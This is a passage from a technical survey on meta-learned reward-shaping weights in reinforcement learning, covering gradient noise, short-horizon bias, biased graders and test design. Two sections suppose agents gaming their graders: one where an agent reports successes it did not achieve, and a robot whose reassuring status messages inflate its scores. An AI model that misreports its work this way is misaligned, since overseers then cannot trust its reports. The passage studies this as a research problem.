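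They suspect that part of the noise comes from multiplying second-derivative matrices, one for each additional update, because such products can amplify random errors. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) studies a meta-gradient that includes such a matrix and splits the bound on its variance into three parts, which come from the curvature, the outer gradient and the inner gradient. An agent can reduce every part except the curvature part by reusing data it has already collected with its current policy. The one-step formula for a shaping weight contains no second derivatives, so it avoids this source of noise.

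Longer inner loops have another source of noise. Once the weight has changed the policy, it influences which episodes the agent collects for later updates. An unbiased meta-gradient includes this effect through an extra term, which Vuorio and colleagues call the sampling correction. The term sums contributions from all the episodes in an inner batch instead of averaging them, so a larger inner batch makes it noisier. *Biased Gradient Estimate with Drastic Variance Reduction for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, 2021) gives examples in which the variance of the unbiased estimate grows in proportion to the number of inner episodes. Tang also derives a biased estimate whose variance is inversely proportional to that number, and shows that most earlier programs used variants of it, despite claims that their estimates were unbiased.

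Vuorio and colleagues measured both effects in a bandit where the outer loop learned two learning rates, one for early and one for late training. The variance of the unbiased estimate, which covered all of training, was several orders of magnitude higher than that of the uncorrected one-step estimate, partly because the one-step gradients were about ten times smaller. Evolution strategies had lower variance than the unbiased estimate in this test.

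The outer loop trained a small network to set the agent's entropy bonus in a gridworld where two objects swapped rewards every 6,400 steps. The sampling correction seemed to help when the outer loop's horizon was only a few updates, but made learning very slow at longer horizons. Evolution strategies learned quickly and then drifted away from the good solution. Vuorio and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they tested was good enough to train complex learned settings. A single shaping weight is much simpler, but the methods' shortcomings would affect learning a whole reward function.

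### Baselines and an outer critic

A baseline is a number, usually the predicted average return, that the agent subtracts from each return before computing the gradient. Subtracting it leaves the gradient's mean unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a baseline consistently lowered the variance of its policy gradients. The reduction was largest with few samples and almost disappeared with many.

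A baseline hardly helps when successes are rare. Subtracting the average return of 0.0175 lowers the bandit's requirement at (0.5, 0.5, 0) from 11,200 episodes to 11,000. If the two actions succeeded at rates of 0.98 and 0.975 instead, the requirement would be about 626,000 episodes without a baseline and 14,000 with one. A baseline removes the noise caused by usually high returns, but most returns here are already zero. It also makes the meta-gradient nonzero in most empty batches, because failures then count as slightly worse than average, but an empty batch still contains little information about which action is better.

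A poorly chosen baseline can be worse than none. The agent's usual *critic*, the network that predicts returns, learns to predict the combined reward. With a weight of 1 on the proxy, the average combined reward at (0.5, 0.5, 0) is 0.5175. Using this average as the baseline for true returns raises the number of episodes needed from 11,200 to 171,000.

A separate *outer critic* that predicts true return solves this problem. *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre, 2022) adds one as a second output of the existing critic network, which takes little extra computation. The paper mainly addresses a bias in learning the discount factor. For a shaping weight, the outer critic must learn from the same rare successes as the outer loop, so it may be inaccurate when it would be most useful.

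### Averaging and smaller steps

Averaging over many updates reduces noise as much as a larger batch does, provided the policy barely changes in the meantime. With 100 episodes per update, 11,200 episodes take 112 updates. In the earlier run with exact gradients, the weight passed the harmful threshold after about 15 updates. An agent that waits for enough evidence before changing the weight may be averaging over policies for which the derivative had different signs.

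A small outer step size has a similar drawback. With a step size of 0.1 instead of 1, one lucky success moves the weight by only 0.00025 instead of 0.0025. But the weight also takes ten times as many updates to fall, and the policy trains on the misleading reward in the meantime.

A designer can measure the noise in a gradient estimate before relying on it. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) does this for the ordinary policy gradient by splitting each batch into $m$ equal parts and computing a gradient for each. The variance between these gradients, divided by $m$, estimates the variance of their average. The same calculation works for a meta-gradient, and the agent could change the weight only when the average meta-gradient is at least two standard errors from zero.

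This check can fail badly when the agent almost always picks the action the proxy favors. If the agent picks the second action 99% of the time, about 14% of batches of 10,000 episodes contain no success with the first action. Such a batch typically contains about 150 successes with the second action, all of which push the weight up. Without a baseline, the estimate then appears to be about 12 standard errors from zero, in the wrong direction. The measured spread doesn't account for rare successes missing from the batch, so the designer also needs to check how often the agent tried the alternatives.

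### Starting low and continuing to explore

The easiest precaution is to learn few weights and start them low. A designer can begin with a single weight and split it only when they have enough data to tell that two situations need different values. Starting low keeps a bad proxy from dominating the agent's behavior before the first true returns arrive. The docking robot's designer can calculate a safe limit without any true returns, because shuttling becomes better than docking only at a weight of about 0.02.

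But if the weight starts at zero and the robot can't find the dock without the bonus, every batch is empty, the meta-gradient is zero and the weight never rises. A low starting weight also doesn't protect the bandit's agent for long, because the derivative at the uniform policy is positive.

Continued exploration addresses the lack of evidence more directly, since it keeps the agent trying actions that the proxy discourages. However, forcing the policy itself to explore can make the proxy look helpful, as a large entropy bonus did. The derivative is already positive if the agent picks the first and third actions 5% of the time each.

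The agent can avoid this by collecting separate exploratory episodes and using importance ratios to correct for the difference between the two policies. Suppose it normally picks the second action 99% of the time but chooses equally between the first two in its exploratory episodes. Exploratory episodes with the first action get an importance ratio of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, and those with the second get $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$. The number of episodes needed falls from 320,000 to 11,200, the same as before the proxy came to dominate the policy. The derivative is still about 640 times smaller than at (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the agent must also scale up its outer step to make use of the estimate.

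Exploratory episodes carry little risk in this bandit, but a physical robot may damage something while trying alternatives. In a long task, random exploration may never produce a successful sequence of actions. Importance ratios also multiply over the steps of an episode, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate and add back much of the noise that exploration was meant to remove.

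## Which errors in the weight's gradient remain however much data is collected?

More episodes make an estimated meta-gradient more precise, but it can still converge to a value different from the weight's effect on the fully trained agent's true return. In the bandit, the one-step rule made a proxy misleading even though its gradients contained no noise.

### Looking too few updates ahead

The bandit's rising weight is an example of *short-horizon bias*. The outer loop evaluates a weight by its effect after a few policy updates instead of at the end of training, when any weight above 0.005 reduces the agent's true return by a quarter.

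Looking a little further ahead doesn't help. Suppose two agents start from the uniform policy and train with exact gradients and a step size of 1, one with a weight of zero on the proxy and the other with a weight of 0.1. After 100 updates, the agent with the weight of 0.1 has the higher true return, 0.0146 compared with 0.0137. The agent with the weight of zero overtakes it only after about 170 updates.

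Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named the bias in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, which studies learning rates, the step sizes of ordinary neural network training. They used a toy problem whose loss curves steeply in some directions and gently in others, with random noise in every gradient. The noise moves the parameters back and forth along the steep directions. Cutting the learning rate reduces this movement and lowers the loss immediately, but the parameters then hardly move along the gentle directions. With 1,000 directions and 250 steps, a schedule that minimized the loss one step ahead ended at a loss of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 4.25 for a schedule tuned for the final loss.

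The same thing happened in real networks. On a handwritten-digit task, Wu and colleagues tuned one schedule for the loss after 100 steps and another for the loss after 20,000. By step 20,000, the first schedule's training loss was more than a thousand times higher than the second's. Adjusting the learning rate during training, with a lookahead of five steps, also lowered the rate far too quickly.

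When they removed the noise from the toy problem, the greedy schedule was optimal. They therefore suggest using larger batches, or rescaling the parameters so that the loss curves about equally in all directions. Neither would help the bandit's agent, which already has exact gradients. Its outer loop goes wrong because the proxy helps early in training but does harm later.

### Longer horizons and bootstrapped targets

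An outer loop can differentiate through more updates, but this takes more memory and may make training unstable. *PERK* (2025), a method for reasoning over long texts, saves memory by cutting the calculation short, which makes its meta-gradients slightly less accurate. In *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), differentiating through ten updates of a four-layer network was like differentiating a network with 40 layers, and the paper gives this as a probable reason that training was unstable.

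The extra steps don't always improve the derivative either. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) shows that a derivative taken through an iterative solver can move away from the correct value before approaching it. Leaving out the earliest steps of the derivative calculation reduces the problem and saves memory. Starting each inner loop from the previous solution, as BARFI does, has a similar effect. The accuracy lost to truncation depends on the task. *DRILL* (2026) compared exact and truncated meta-gradients in two small environments and estimated that each additional term removes about 36% of the remaining error in a gridworld and 27% in a set of robot-arm tasks.

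*Persistent evolution strategies* remove truncation bias without storing the whole run. The method cuts a long training run into short segments and makes a small random change to the learned settings in each. It then relates each segment's result to the sum of all the changes so far, so that it counts the late effects of early changes. *Celo2* (2026) and *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) both use it to train optimizers, the programs that update a network's parameters. For a shaping weight, the training run would still have to be long enough to show the weight's effect on the final policy. In the bandit, there is no sign in the first 100 updates that the weight of 0.1 leads to a worse final policy.

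*Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to look ahead with less computation. The agent makes one or more updates with its current settings. It then trains a little longer, takes a last step on the true objective alone, and treats the resulting policy as a fixed target. The outer loop changes the settings so that the first updates would have brought the agent closer to that target. The program does not need to differentiate through the extra updates.

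The method was tested on 57 Atari games, with three random seeds and 200 million frames per game. With ordinary one-step meta-gradients, the agent's median score was about 350% of human performance. With a target one step ahead, the median rose to about 500%, and matching the value estimates as well as the policy raised it to 520%. A target four steps ahead, with a change to gradient clipping, gave a median of 610%. Looking further ahead accounted for only about 30% of the total gain. The rest came from how the method scaled the target's update and how it measured distance to the target. The method ran 20% slower than the ordinary method at one step, but much faster than differentiating through four updates.

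Flennerhag and colleagues learned the weight on an entropy bonus in a gridworld where two objects swapped rewards every 100,000 steps. Longer horizons did not clearly help ordinary meta-gradients. They did help bootstrapped ones up to a point, but targets too far ahead kept the agent from adapting quickly. The paper guarantees improvement only for a single small change to the settings, with no noise in the gradients.

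Bootstrapping would not fix the problem in the bandit unless the target were many updates ahead. Starting from the uniform policy with a weight of zero, the probability of the second action first rises and then falls as the agent learns to avoid the third. If the outer loop matches action probabilities after one update, the target must lie about 190 updates ahead before it pushes the weight down. With a starting weight of 0.1, the agent trains towards the second action on its way to the target, so the target pushes the weight up however far ahead it lies. Flennerhag and colleagues found that training can break down when the target comes entirely from the learned update rule. A designer could instead train the target policy on the true reward alone, but this requires more true returns.

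Recent language-model methods still have the bias. *MetaOPD* (2026), which learns a weight for each token in distillation, differentiates through the optimizer's full update, including gradient clipping. But like the method of He and colleagues, it accounts for the weights' effect only one update ahead.

### Errors in the computed derivative

Even a one-step derivative can be wrong on average if the program estimates it carelessly. The meta-gradient is the product of a true gradient and a proxy gradient, and LIRPG takes both from the same episode. Suppose an agent does this in the bandit at the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0), with a step size of 1. When it picks the second action and succeeds, both estimates point towards that action and their product is +0.5. In every other episode, at least one of the rewards is zero and so is the product. The average over single episodes is

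$$0.5 \times 0.015 \times 0.5 = +0.00375,$$

although the exact derivative is −0.000625. With $n$ episodes in a batch, the average becomes $-0.000625 + 0.004375/n$. Batches of fewer than seven episodes therefore raise the weight on average, and a million such batches would only make the wrong answer more precise. With 100 episodes in a batch, the derivative is about 7% too small.

The agent can avoid this error by multiplying only gradient estimates from different episodes. Subtracting the average true return of 0.0175 also works here, because a typical result of the second action then counts as −0.0025, and the average product is exactly −0.000625. Zheng and colleagues trained a separate value network to predict true returns in their LIRPG experiments, which probably made the error smaller than the basic formula gives. Their importance ratio is also flawed in longer tasks, because it corrects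 for the changed probability of one recorded action but not for the changed chance of reaching that state or of taking the actions that followed.

*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) analyses two other errors. One, called *compositional bias*, arises because the outer loop evaluates a nonlinear function at a noisy policy update. Suppose the function is $x^2$ and the exact update would give $x = 1$, but sampled updates give 0.5 or 1.5 equally often. The average of the squares is 1.25 instead of 1, and averaging over more outer updates won't remove the difference.

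A larger inner batch does reduce compositional bias. For $K$ inner updates with $n$ episodes each, Liu and colleagues bound it by a constant times

$$\big((1 + \alpha c)^K - 1\big)\,\frac{\sigma}{c\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the policy gradient and $c$ how quickly that gradient can change. Halving the bound takes four times as many episodes, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of updates. In the bandit, with a weight of zero and 100 episodes per batch, the bias is far below 1% of the derivative. It is also a bias only relative to an agent that trains on exact gradients. Real agents train on sampled ones, so the average over noisy updates may be closer to what the designer wants to know.

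The other error is harder to excuse. With more than one inner update, the chain rule includes the second derivatives of expected return. Their correct formula is

$$\nabla^2 J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G\,\big(\nabla^2 \log \pi + \nabla \log \pi\, \nabla \log \pi^\top\big)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of the sampled actions and $G$ the episode's return. If a program simply differentiates the usual policy-gradient formula on recorded episodes, it keeps the first term and drops the second, which accounts for the way a changed policy collects different episodes. In the bandit, the first term depends on the average return but not on which action earned it. A program without the second term therefore gets a matrix with no information about which action is better, however many episodes it uses. Hu and colleagues' incremental meta-gradient has the same gap.

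Liu and colleagues measured the effect on LIRPG in small random tasks where they could calculate the exact meta-gradient. With one inner update, plain automatic differentiation did about as well as a corrected estimator. With five, the uncorrected estimates had little correlation with the exact gradient, while the corrected ones still correlated fairly well. The correction replaces each log-probability with the ratio of the action's probability to a frozen copy of it, which restores most of the missing term. It also improved performance substantially on eight Atari games, in tests that computed the meta-gradient over three updates and used five seeds per game. Without the correction, the three-update method did worse than an agent with fixed settings.

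### An outer value function with the wrong target

Many agents estimate a return by adding up the rewards of a few steps and using a critic to predict the rest. If the critic has learned to predict the inner loop's reward, the outer loop's estimate of true return is wrong, even if the critic predicts that reward perfectly.

Bonnet and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 for a learned discount factor. Their test task was a chain in which the best choice was rewarded only after a long delay. The discount started at 0.95, too low for the agent to prefer that choice. A critic with this discount undervalues late rewards, so the outer loop also favoured quick rewards and lowered the discount when it should have raised it. Both ordinary and bootstrapped meta-gradients failed, in ten seeds each. The agents had exact value functions, so more data could not have helped. With an outer critic that used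 the correct discount, both methods found the best policy. On Snake, where critics had to be learned, agents with and without the outer critic eventually reached the maximum return, but those with it got there sooner.

A shaping weight creates a similar error, though Bonnet and colleagues did not test one. Suppose the docking robot shuttles in front of its dock with a weight of 0.1 on the approach bonus. Its critic, trained on the combined reward, values the position two steps from the dock at about 5. From one step away, the outer loop therefore estimates the return from stepping back as $0.99 \times 5 \approx 5$ and the return from docking as 1. The true return from shuttling is zero. The outer loop would raise the weight on the bonus because its estimate counts the bonus as true reward. An outer critic would avoid this error too.

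### Overfitting to a few true returns

An outer loop that keeps reusing the same scores can fit the random errors in them. Suppose the hospital robot's 20 scored runs were equally good, and their scores differ only through random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will then be about 1.9 points above the average. With a separate weight for each situation, the outer loop may learn to reward specifically what the robot did in that run. The estimated return would then rise by nearly two points without any improvement in the true return.

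A single shared weight is less able to fit such accidents. With a flexible weight function, the estimate keeps improving on the reused scores, so the outer loop's objective does not reveal the problem. New scores would reveal it, but if they are also added to the training set, the designer needs others for the final check.

Research on tuning other settings suggests how often this matters. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed a large body of benchmark results and found that tuning on validation data led to worse performance on new data more often than researchers had assumed. The effect was usually mild but occasionally severe. The benchmarks did not include shaping weights, and 20 scored runs may be far less data than a typical validation set.

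Some meta-learning methods already include precautions. Flennerhag and colleagues used separate stored data for each of the extra updates that produced their Atari targets. *MetaOPD* adds a regularization term to its objective to constrain the token weights.

### A true reward that shares the proxy's error

Random scoring errors slow the outer loop, but errors that favour the same actions as the proxy can reverse the sign of the weight's gradient. Suppose the recorder in the bandit example counts 1% of the second action's failures as successes. That action's recorded success rate is then $0.015 + 0.985 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0249$, above the first action's 0.02. At the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0), the derivative changes from −0.000625 to about +0.0006, so the outer loop raises the weight. An error rate of just over half a percent is enough to reverse the ranking of the two actions. The earlier sensor,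 which flipped 5% of all results at random, left the first action ahead and so only increased the number of episodes needed.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) considers a language model trained on pairs of answers, where some labels name the wrong answer as the better one. In an idealized setting, it proves that an outer loop can choose weights that lead to the same policy as correct labels would, provided the outer loop's own labels are correct. If those labels share the inner labels' errors, then by the same argument, the weights lead to the policy that the errors favour.

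Automated judges do make errors that point in one direction. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. Their most common error, accepting an unfinished task as a success, made up about two-thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each judge's. The judges relied far more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they missed failed runs that ended with a claim of success. If a designer used such a judge for the true reward and added a shaping bonus for a clear closing report, the outer loop could raise the bonus's weight as the agent learned to report successes it hadn't had.

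A bias toward length is a more familiar case. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.47 between response length and the score from a language reward model, in four uncorrected measurements. Using human judgements instead may not remove the bias, because the preferred answers in human preference data are also longer on average than the rejected ones, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). If both the proxy and the grader favour length, raising the weight on length will improve the recorded return that the outer loop optimises.

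Some of this correlation is legitimate because people often want detail and detail takes words, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out. Removing all of it can therefore do damage. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier corrections that weakened the link between reward and length but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. It also warns that correcting one bias can shift the policy's optimization toward another. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), a training penalty meant to remove the false link between length and reward worked better than subtracting a length penalty from an ordinary reward model's score.

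If each judge's score is the true quality plus an error $b$ common to all judges and an individual error, averaging over more judges shrinks the individual errors but leaves $b$ unchanged. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point, and notes that judges from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. A designer also needs some evidence of a different kind, such as a check of the files the agent was supposed to change.

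### When the policy can influence its own score

Besides any fixed bias in the grader, a policy may also be able to change what the grader reports. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn what to value while acting on what they have learned so far. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, in a world where bankers earn reward more easily. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose what it is rewarded for by choosing which parent to ask.

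The paper calls a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can shift the reward function it can expect to learn. Being *uninfluenceable* is a stricter condition than not being riggable, and requires the reward function to depend only on facts about the environment. In the paper's chess example, a coin decides which side the agent plays, and the agent earns its reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns them by losing, which is much easier. The chance that the reward favours white is still one half, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent has reversed what it was meant to learn.

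Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on the parents example in a small gridworld. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, the money was worth 10 to a banker, and the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary agent with a *counterfactual* one, which used the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy of going to the mother.

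| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent, by its own measure | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to give either answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent never asked. It stayed officially undecided, took the money and counted half of its value. In the last row it asked the father because he was closer, so it often pursued the wrong career.

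An outer loop that learns a shaping weight has a similar weakness if the policy can affect the scoring. Suppose the hospital robot's engineers score its runs partly from status messages that the robot writes, and a proxy rewards reassuring messages. A higher weight on that proxy improves the scores, so the outer loop raises the weight even if the robot's work gets no better. The counterfactual remedy would base the score on evidence that the trained policy cannot alter, under rules fixed before training.

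If the rules are fixed in advance, the engineers can't correct a scoring mistake they discover halfway through. For agents with badly specified rewards, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead recommends that designers keep updating the proxy as the agent interacts with them. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

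## Do the published tests show that misleading proxies are reliably rejected?

Hu et al. and Gupta et al. both trained agents that recovered from misleading proxies. The same proxies ruined training when they were simply added to the true reward. A designer with a new proxy needs to know whether an agent would also recover in a single training run, without a simulator for tuning the method first.

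### A definition of reliable rejection

A method *reliably rejects* misleading proxies if, in nearly every training run, the proxy's influence ends up near zero or harmlessly reversed, and the agent's true return is at least as high as that of an agent trained without the proxy. Both agents must learn from the same number of true returns. The method must also keep helpful proxies with the same settings, because otherwise a program that set every weight to zero would pass.

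Showing that a method works nearly every time takes many runs. If all $n$ runs succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 45% for five runs, 26% for ten and 14% for 20. Bringing the limit below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure.

Averages can also hide failed runs, and a designer who trains only one robot could get one of those. In MountainCar with the speed proxy, where each episode earns either 1 or 0, BARFI's average true return was 0.90 ± 0.1. If the ± is a standard error over 20 runs, some runs must have done much worse than others. For example, 18 runs that always succeeded and two that always failed would have an average of 0.90 and a standard error of 0.07.

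The weight alone does not fully measure the proxy's influence, because a method such as BARFI can also change the discount factor. A better test is to freeze the learned reward and train new policies on it, as Hu and colleagues did with the harmful proxy in cartpole. In a small task, one can calculate the best policy for the frozen reward and check whether it is also best for the true reward.

### Why plain addition is too easy to beat

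In the three-action bandit, plain addition of the proxy with a weight of 0.1 ends at a true return of 0.015. A method that reached 0.016 would beat that, but the designer would do better to delete the proxy, because an agent that ignores it gets 0.02.

A method can beat plain addition without using true returns. If a program multiplies the weight by 0.99 after every policy update, a starting weight of 0.1 drops below the harmful threshold of 0.005 after about 300 updates, whatever the proxy is. By then, a helpful proxy would have had time to speed up early learning. The fading advice of Behboudian and colleagues works on a similar principle. An outer loop that uses up true returns should therefore have to do better than a fixed schedule that uses none.

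Hu and colleagues call a direct comparison with PPO "meaningless" in their harmful-proxy test because the proxy inevitably hurts training, so they plot PPO's earlier result only as a reference line. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether the weights adapt, but a designer who can leave the proxy out needs this comparison. They also say that their MuJoCo scores may fall short of the best published ones because the proxy makes the task harder. If so, the proxy still hurt performance despite the learned weights.

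Training without the proxy can also be too weak a standard. If success is so rare that the agent learns nothing from the true reward alone, any method can match the agent's return of zero. The test then also needs to compare the method with the best fixed weight a designer could find using the same number of true returns.

### What the tests covered

The table compares the main LIRPG, BiPaRS and BARFI experiments with these requirements. "Wrong everywhere" means that reversing the proxy would make it helpful.

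| Test | Misleading proxy | True reward | Noise added to true reward | Seeds | Trained without proxy | Searched fixed weight, equal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIRPG, Atari | None | Game score | None | 5 | Yes | Not applicable |
| LIRPG, MuJoCo | None | Every 20 steps | None | 10 | Yes | Not applicable |
| BiPaRS, cartpole | Wrong everywhere | −1 for a fall | None | 20 | Earlier result as reference | No |
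| BiPaRS, cartpole | Random | −1 for a fall | None | 20 | Earlier result as reference | No |
| BiPaRS, MuJoCo | Torque penalty | Every step | None | 10 | No | No |
| BARFI, CartPole | Wrong everywhere | Every step | None | 20 | No | No |
| BARFI, MountainCar | Speed, partly right | 1 at the top | None | 20 | Indirectly | No |
| BARFI, GridWorld | Bonus at the centre | 100 at the goal | None | 40 | Indirectly | No |
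| BARFI, HalfCheetah | Torque penalty, four times the standard size | Every step | None | 15 | No | No |

"Indirectly" refers to the agents with potential-based shaping, which can substitute for agents without a proxy when the proxy depends only on the state.

None of the tests listed meets every requirement. In CartPole, Hu and colleagues gave BiPaRS a different outer learning rate for the helpful proxy. BARFI used one set of settings in CartPole, but that test did not include an agent trained without a proxy for comparison.

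The GridWorld test, which resembles the docking robot's problem, was run with the most seeds. But Gupta and colleagues did not vary how often an untrained agent reaches the goal, so the test doesn't show at what success rate the outer loop stops working.

None of these experiments added errors to the recorded true reward or withheld the scores of most episodes, so they provide no evidence about cases like the hospital robot, whose engineers score 20 runs in 10,000.

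A weight found by search could have been a strong competitor. In HalfCheetah, a designer who started with the quadrupled torque penalty and tried weights of 1 and 0.25 would have found that 0.25 works, because it restores the standard penalty, with which plain addition succeeded. Hu and colleagues tested a single weight, but the outer loop learned it, so their test doesn't substitute for such a search.

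A fair comparison would also give the search as much data as the experimenters used for tuning. Gupta and colleagues tried various step sizes, penalties and inner-loop lengths, usually with around ten seeds, and then chose the best settings for each environment. Their experiments took the equivalent of 15 to 16 years of computing on a single processor thread. When they varied one setting at a time in GridWorld, with 50 runs for each value, the step sizes for the policy and the learned reward made a large difference, but most other settings mattered little.

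In a simulator, the true returns used for tuning are very easy to collect. For the hospital robot, trying six settings with ten seeds each would take 60 training runs. The designer could use the same 60 runs to compare six fixed weights, one of them zero.

### Comparisons by other groups

A comparison by another group is stronger evidence than one by a method's inventor, who knows how to tune the method and chooses the tasks. Hu and colleagues did not compare their method with LIRPG, and Gupta and colleagues did not compare theirs with LIRPG or BiPaRS. Gupta and colleagues criticize methods of this kind because they often account for only one or a few future policy updates, but they tested this criticism only with the version of BARFI that differentiates through recorded updates.

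Zhang and colleagues independently tested LIRPG in a MuJoCo comparison. Their tasks contained no misleading proxy, so the comparison measured how well the methods learn a reward, not how well they reject a misleading one.

The same distinction applies to several newer methods. EXPLORS, which Devidze and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds an explicit incentive to explore. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* argues that earlier self-supervised methods, including LIRPG, lack this incentive and so might fail when rewards are extremely sparse, which is a different problem from keeping a bad proxy.

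Mguni and colleagues (2023) set up a game in which one player learns the shaping reward and the other learns the policy. Ma and colleagues (2024) train an *assistant reward agent* that observes the main agent's behaviour and supplies a frequent extra reward. It learns by reinforcement to increase the main agent's true return. According to Bahrpeyma, this improved learning speed and stability on continuous-control tasks with sparse rewards.

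Bahrpeyma classifies the three newer methods as drawing their shaping reward from the agent's own estimates. BiPaRS and BARFI also use a proxy specified by the designer. If one of the newer methods beat BiPaRS or BARFI on a sparse task, the reason might be that it explored better. A test of whether methods reject misleading proxies would have to give every method the same misleading proxy and include an agent that never receives it.

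A 2025 method by Wang and colleagues is closer to the designer's problem. A teacher program adjusts the weights on several auxiliary rewards as a student agent improves. Bahrpeyma reports that it did better than manually designed rewards in simulated navigation and in driving a physical vehicle off-road. Manually designed rewards are a harder baseline to beat than plain addition, provided the manual design had as much data to work with. But these results don't by themselves show that the teacher would turn off a misleading reward.

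### What the known guarantees cover

A proof could make some of these tests unnecessary. But Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review counted 21 additive methods, and none of them both selects its shaping reward by measured return and preserves exact optimality.

Six of the 21 methods revise the shaping reward according to measured performance on the task. Five of these, including LIRPG, BiPaRS and BARFI, have no theorem that the optimal policy stays the same or that the agent eventually recovers it. The sixth, by Mguni and colleagues, has a proof of convergence, but no proof that it preserves the optimal policy exactly. Six other methods preserve the optimal policy exactly, but they revise the reward using the agent's accumulated experience, such as its value estimates, rather than measured performance.

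The pattern describes the papers Bahrpeyma included, and he cautions that it does not prove an impossibility. He excluded, for example, methods that replace the true reward and two methods whose claimed guarantees he had not verified. He suggests that the gap exists because choosing a reward by its measured effect does not force it into a form that preserves the optimal policy.

Even exact preservation of the optimal policies would not ensure that misleading proxies are reliably rejected, because the theorem covers only optimal policies and the designer has to use the policy that training produces, which may not be optimal. Bahrpeyma points out that the theorem doesn't show that a deep-learning implementation, with stored experience and approximate values, meets its conditions. Potential-based shaping can also make policy-gradient updates noisier. Gupta and colleagues show that, in a one-step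 task, a positive potential at the start does this whenever it is more than twice the reward of every action.

If the bandit's starting state has a potential of 1 and the end of the episode has a potential of 0, every episode's reward falls by 1, so a success earns 0 and a failure earns −1. This shaping changes neither the best action nor the expected gradient. But at the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0), it raises the average squared reward from 0.0175 to 0.9825 and the gradient's variance about 56-fold, so the agent needs about 56 times as many episodes for an equally precise estimate. Subtracting the average shaped reward as a baseline would remove the extra noise, but without that baseline the agent could learn far more slowly than it would with no shaping.

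Other methods guarantee only that the agent recovers in the end. In belief reward shaping, by Marom and Rosman (2018), the designer's reward acts as a prior belief that loses influence as the agent gathers experience. Under suitable conditions, the agent eventually learns the original optimal policy, but this guarantee doesn't limit how much true return it loses in the meantime. Bahrpeyma warns that a wrong prior may not fade quickly enough for a particular task.

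### An experiment that would settle the question

A useful experiment would vary the quality of the proxy and of the true returns independently. The tasks should be small enough that the correct answer can be calculated, such as the bandit and a corridor version of the docking robot. The conditions could be as follows.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Proxy | Helpful; wrong everywhere; right direction but repeatable; right in half the states; random |
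| Untrained agent's success rate | 10%; 1%; 0.1% |
| Errors in the recorded true reward | None; 5% flipped at random; some failures that the proxy favours recorded as successes |
| Episodes scored | All; 1 in 10; 1 in 500 |

A proxy that can be collected repeatedly, such as the approach bonus, has to be tested in the corridor because a bandit episode ends after one action. The full corridor design has 135 combinations. With 60 seeds each, that makes 8,100 training runs per method, which is feasible in a small simulated task. Researchers could then repeat the most informative combinations in MountainCar or with a simulated robot.

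At the hardest setting, an untrained agent produces one scored success in about 500,000 episodes, so every method may fail there. Settings this hard are still worth including because they help locate where each method stops working, which the published tests do not show.

Each learned-weight method should face five controls:

1. An agent that trains on the true reward alone.
2. Plain addition with a fixed weight of 1.
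3. A search over a few fixed weights, including zero, that chooses by recorded true return.
4. A weight that fades on a fixed schedule.
5. The same learned-weight method with the true returns shuffled among the episodes before they reach the outer loop. The inner loop still gets the correct ones.

Shuffling the returns removes nearly all the information about which actions led to success. If the weight on a misleading proxy still falls just as far, something other than the true return is lowering the weight, such as a penalty on large weights.

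Within each condition, all methods should get the same number of episodes and scores, including those used for tuning and for choosing among weights. Researchers should choose the settings in advance on other tasks and keep them the same for every proxy. If a method can also change the discount factor or add a new reward, the test should also include a version that learns only the weight.

The search could compete well with learning the weight even when successes are rare. In the bandit, comparing five finished policies would take about 27,500 scored episodes, or about 5,500 each, plus the episodes needed to train them. Learning the weight takes 11,200 scored episodes to determine the sign of a single derivative at (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the weight must be updated many times.

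The researchers should measure the final policy's return with correct rewards that no method has seen, or calculate it exactly. They should also record the true return lost during training, since a late recovery may not be good enough for a physical robot. For a misleading proxy, a run could pass if its final return is at most 2% below that of the agent trained on true reward alone and the best policy for the frozen learned reward is also best for the true reward. For a helpful proxy, it could pass if it reaches 90% of the best return in at most 1.2 times as many episodes as plain addition. Choosing these margins before the runs begin matters more than their exact values.

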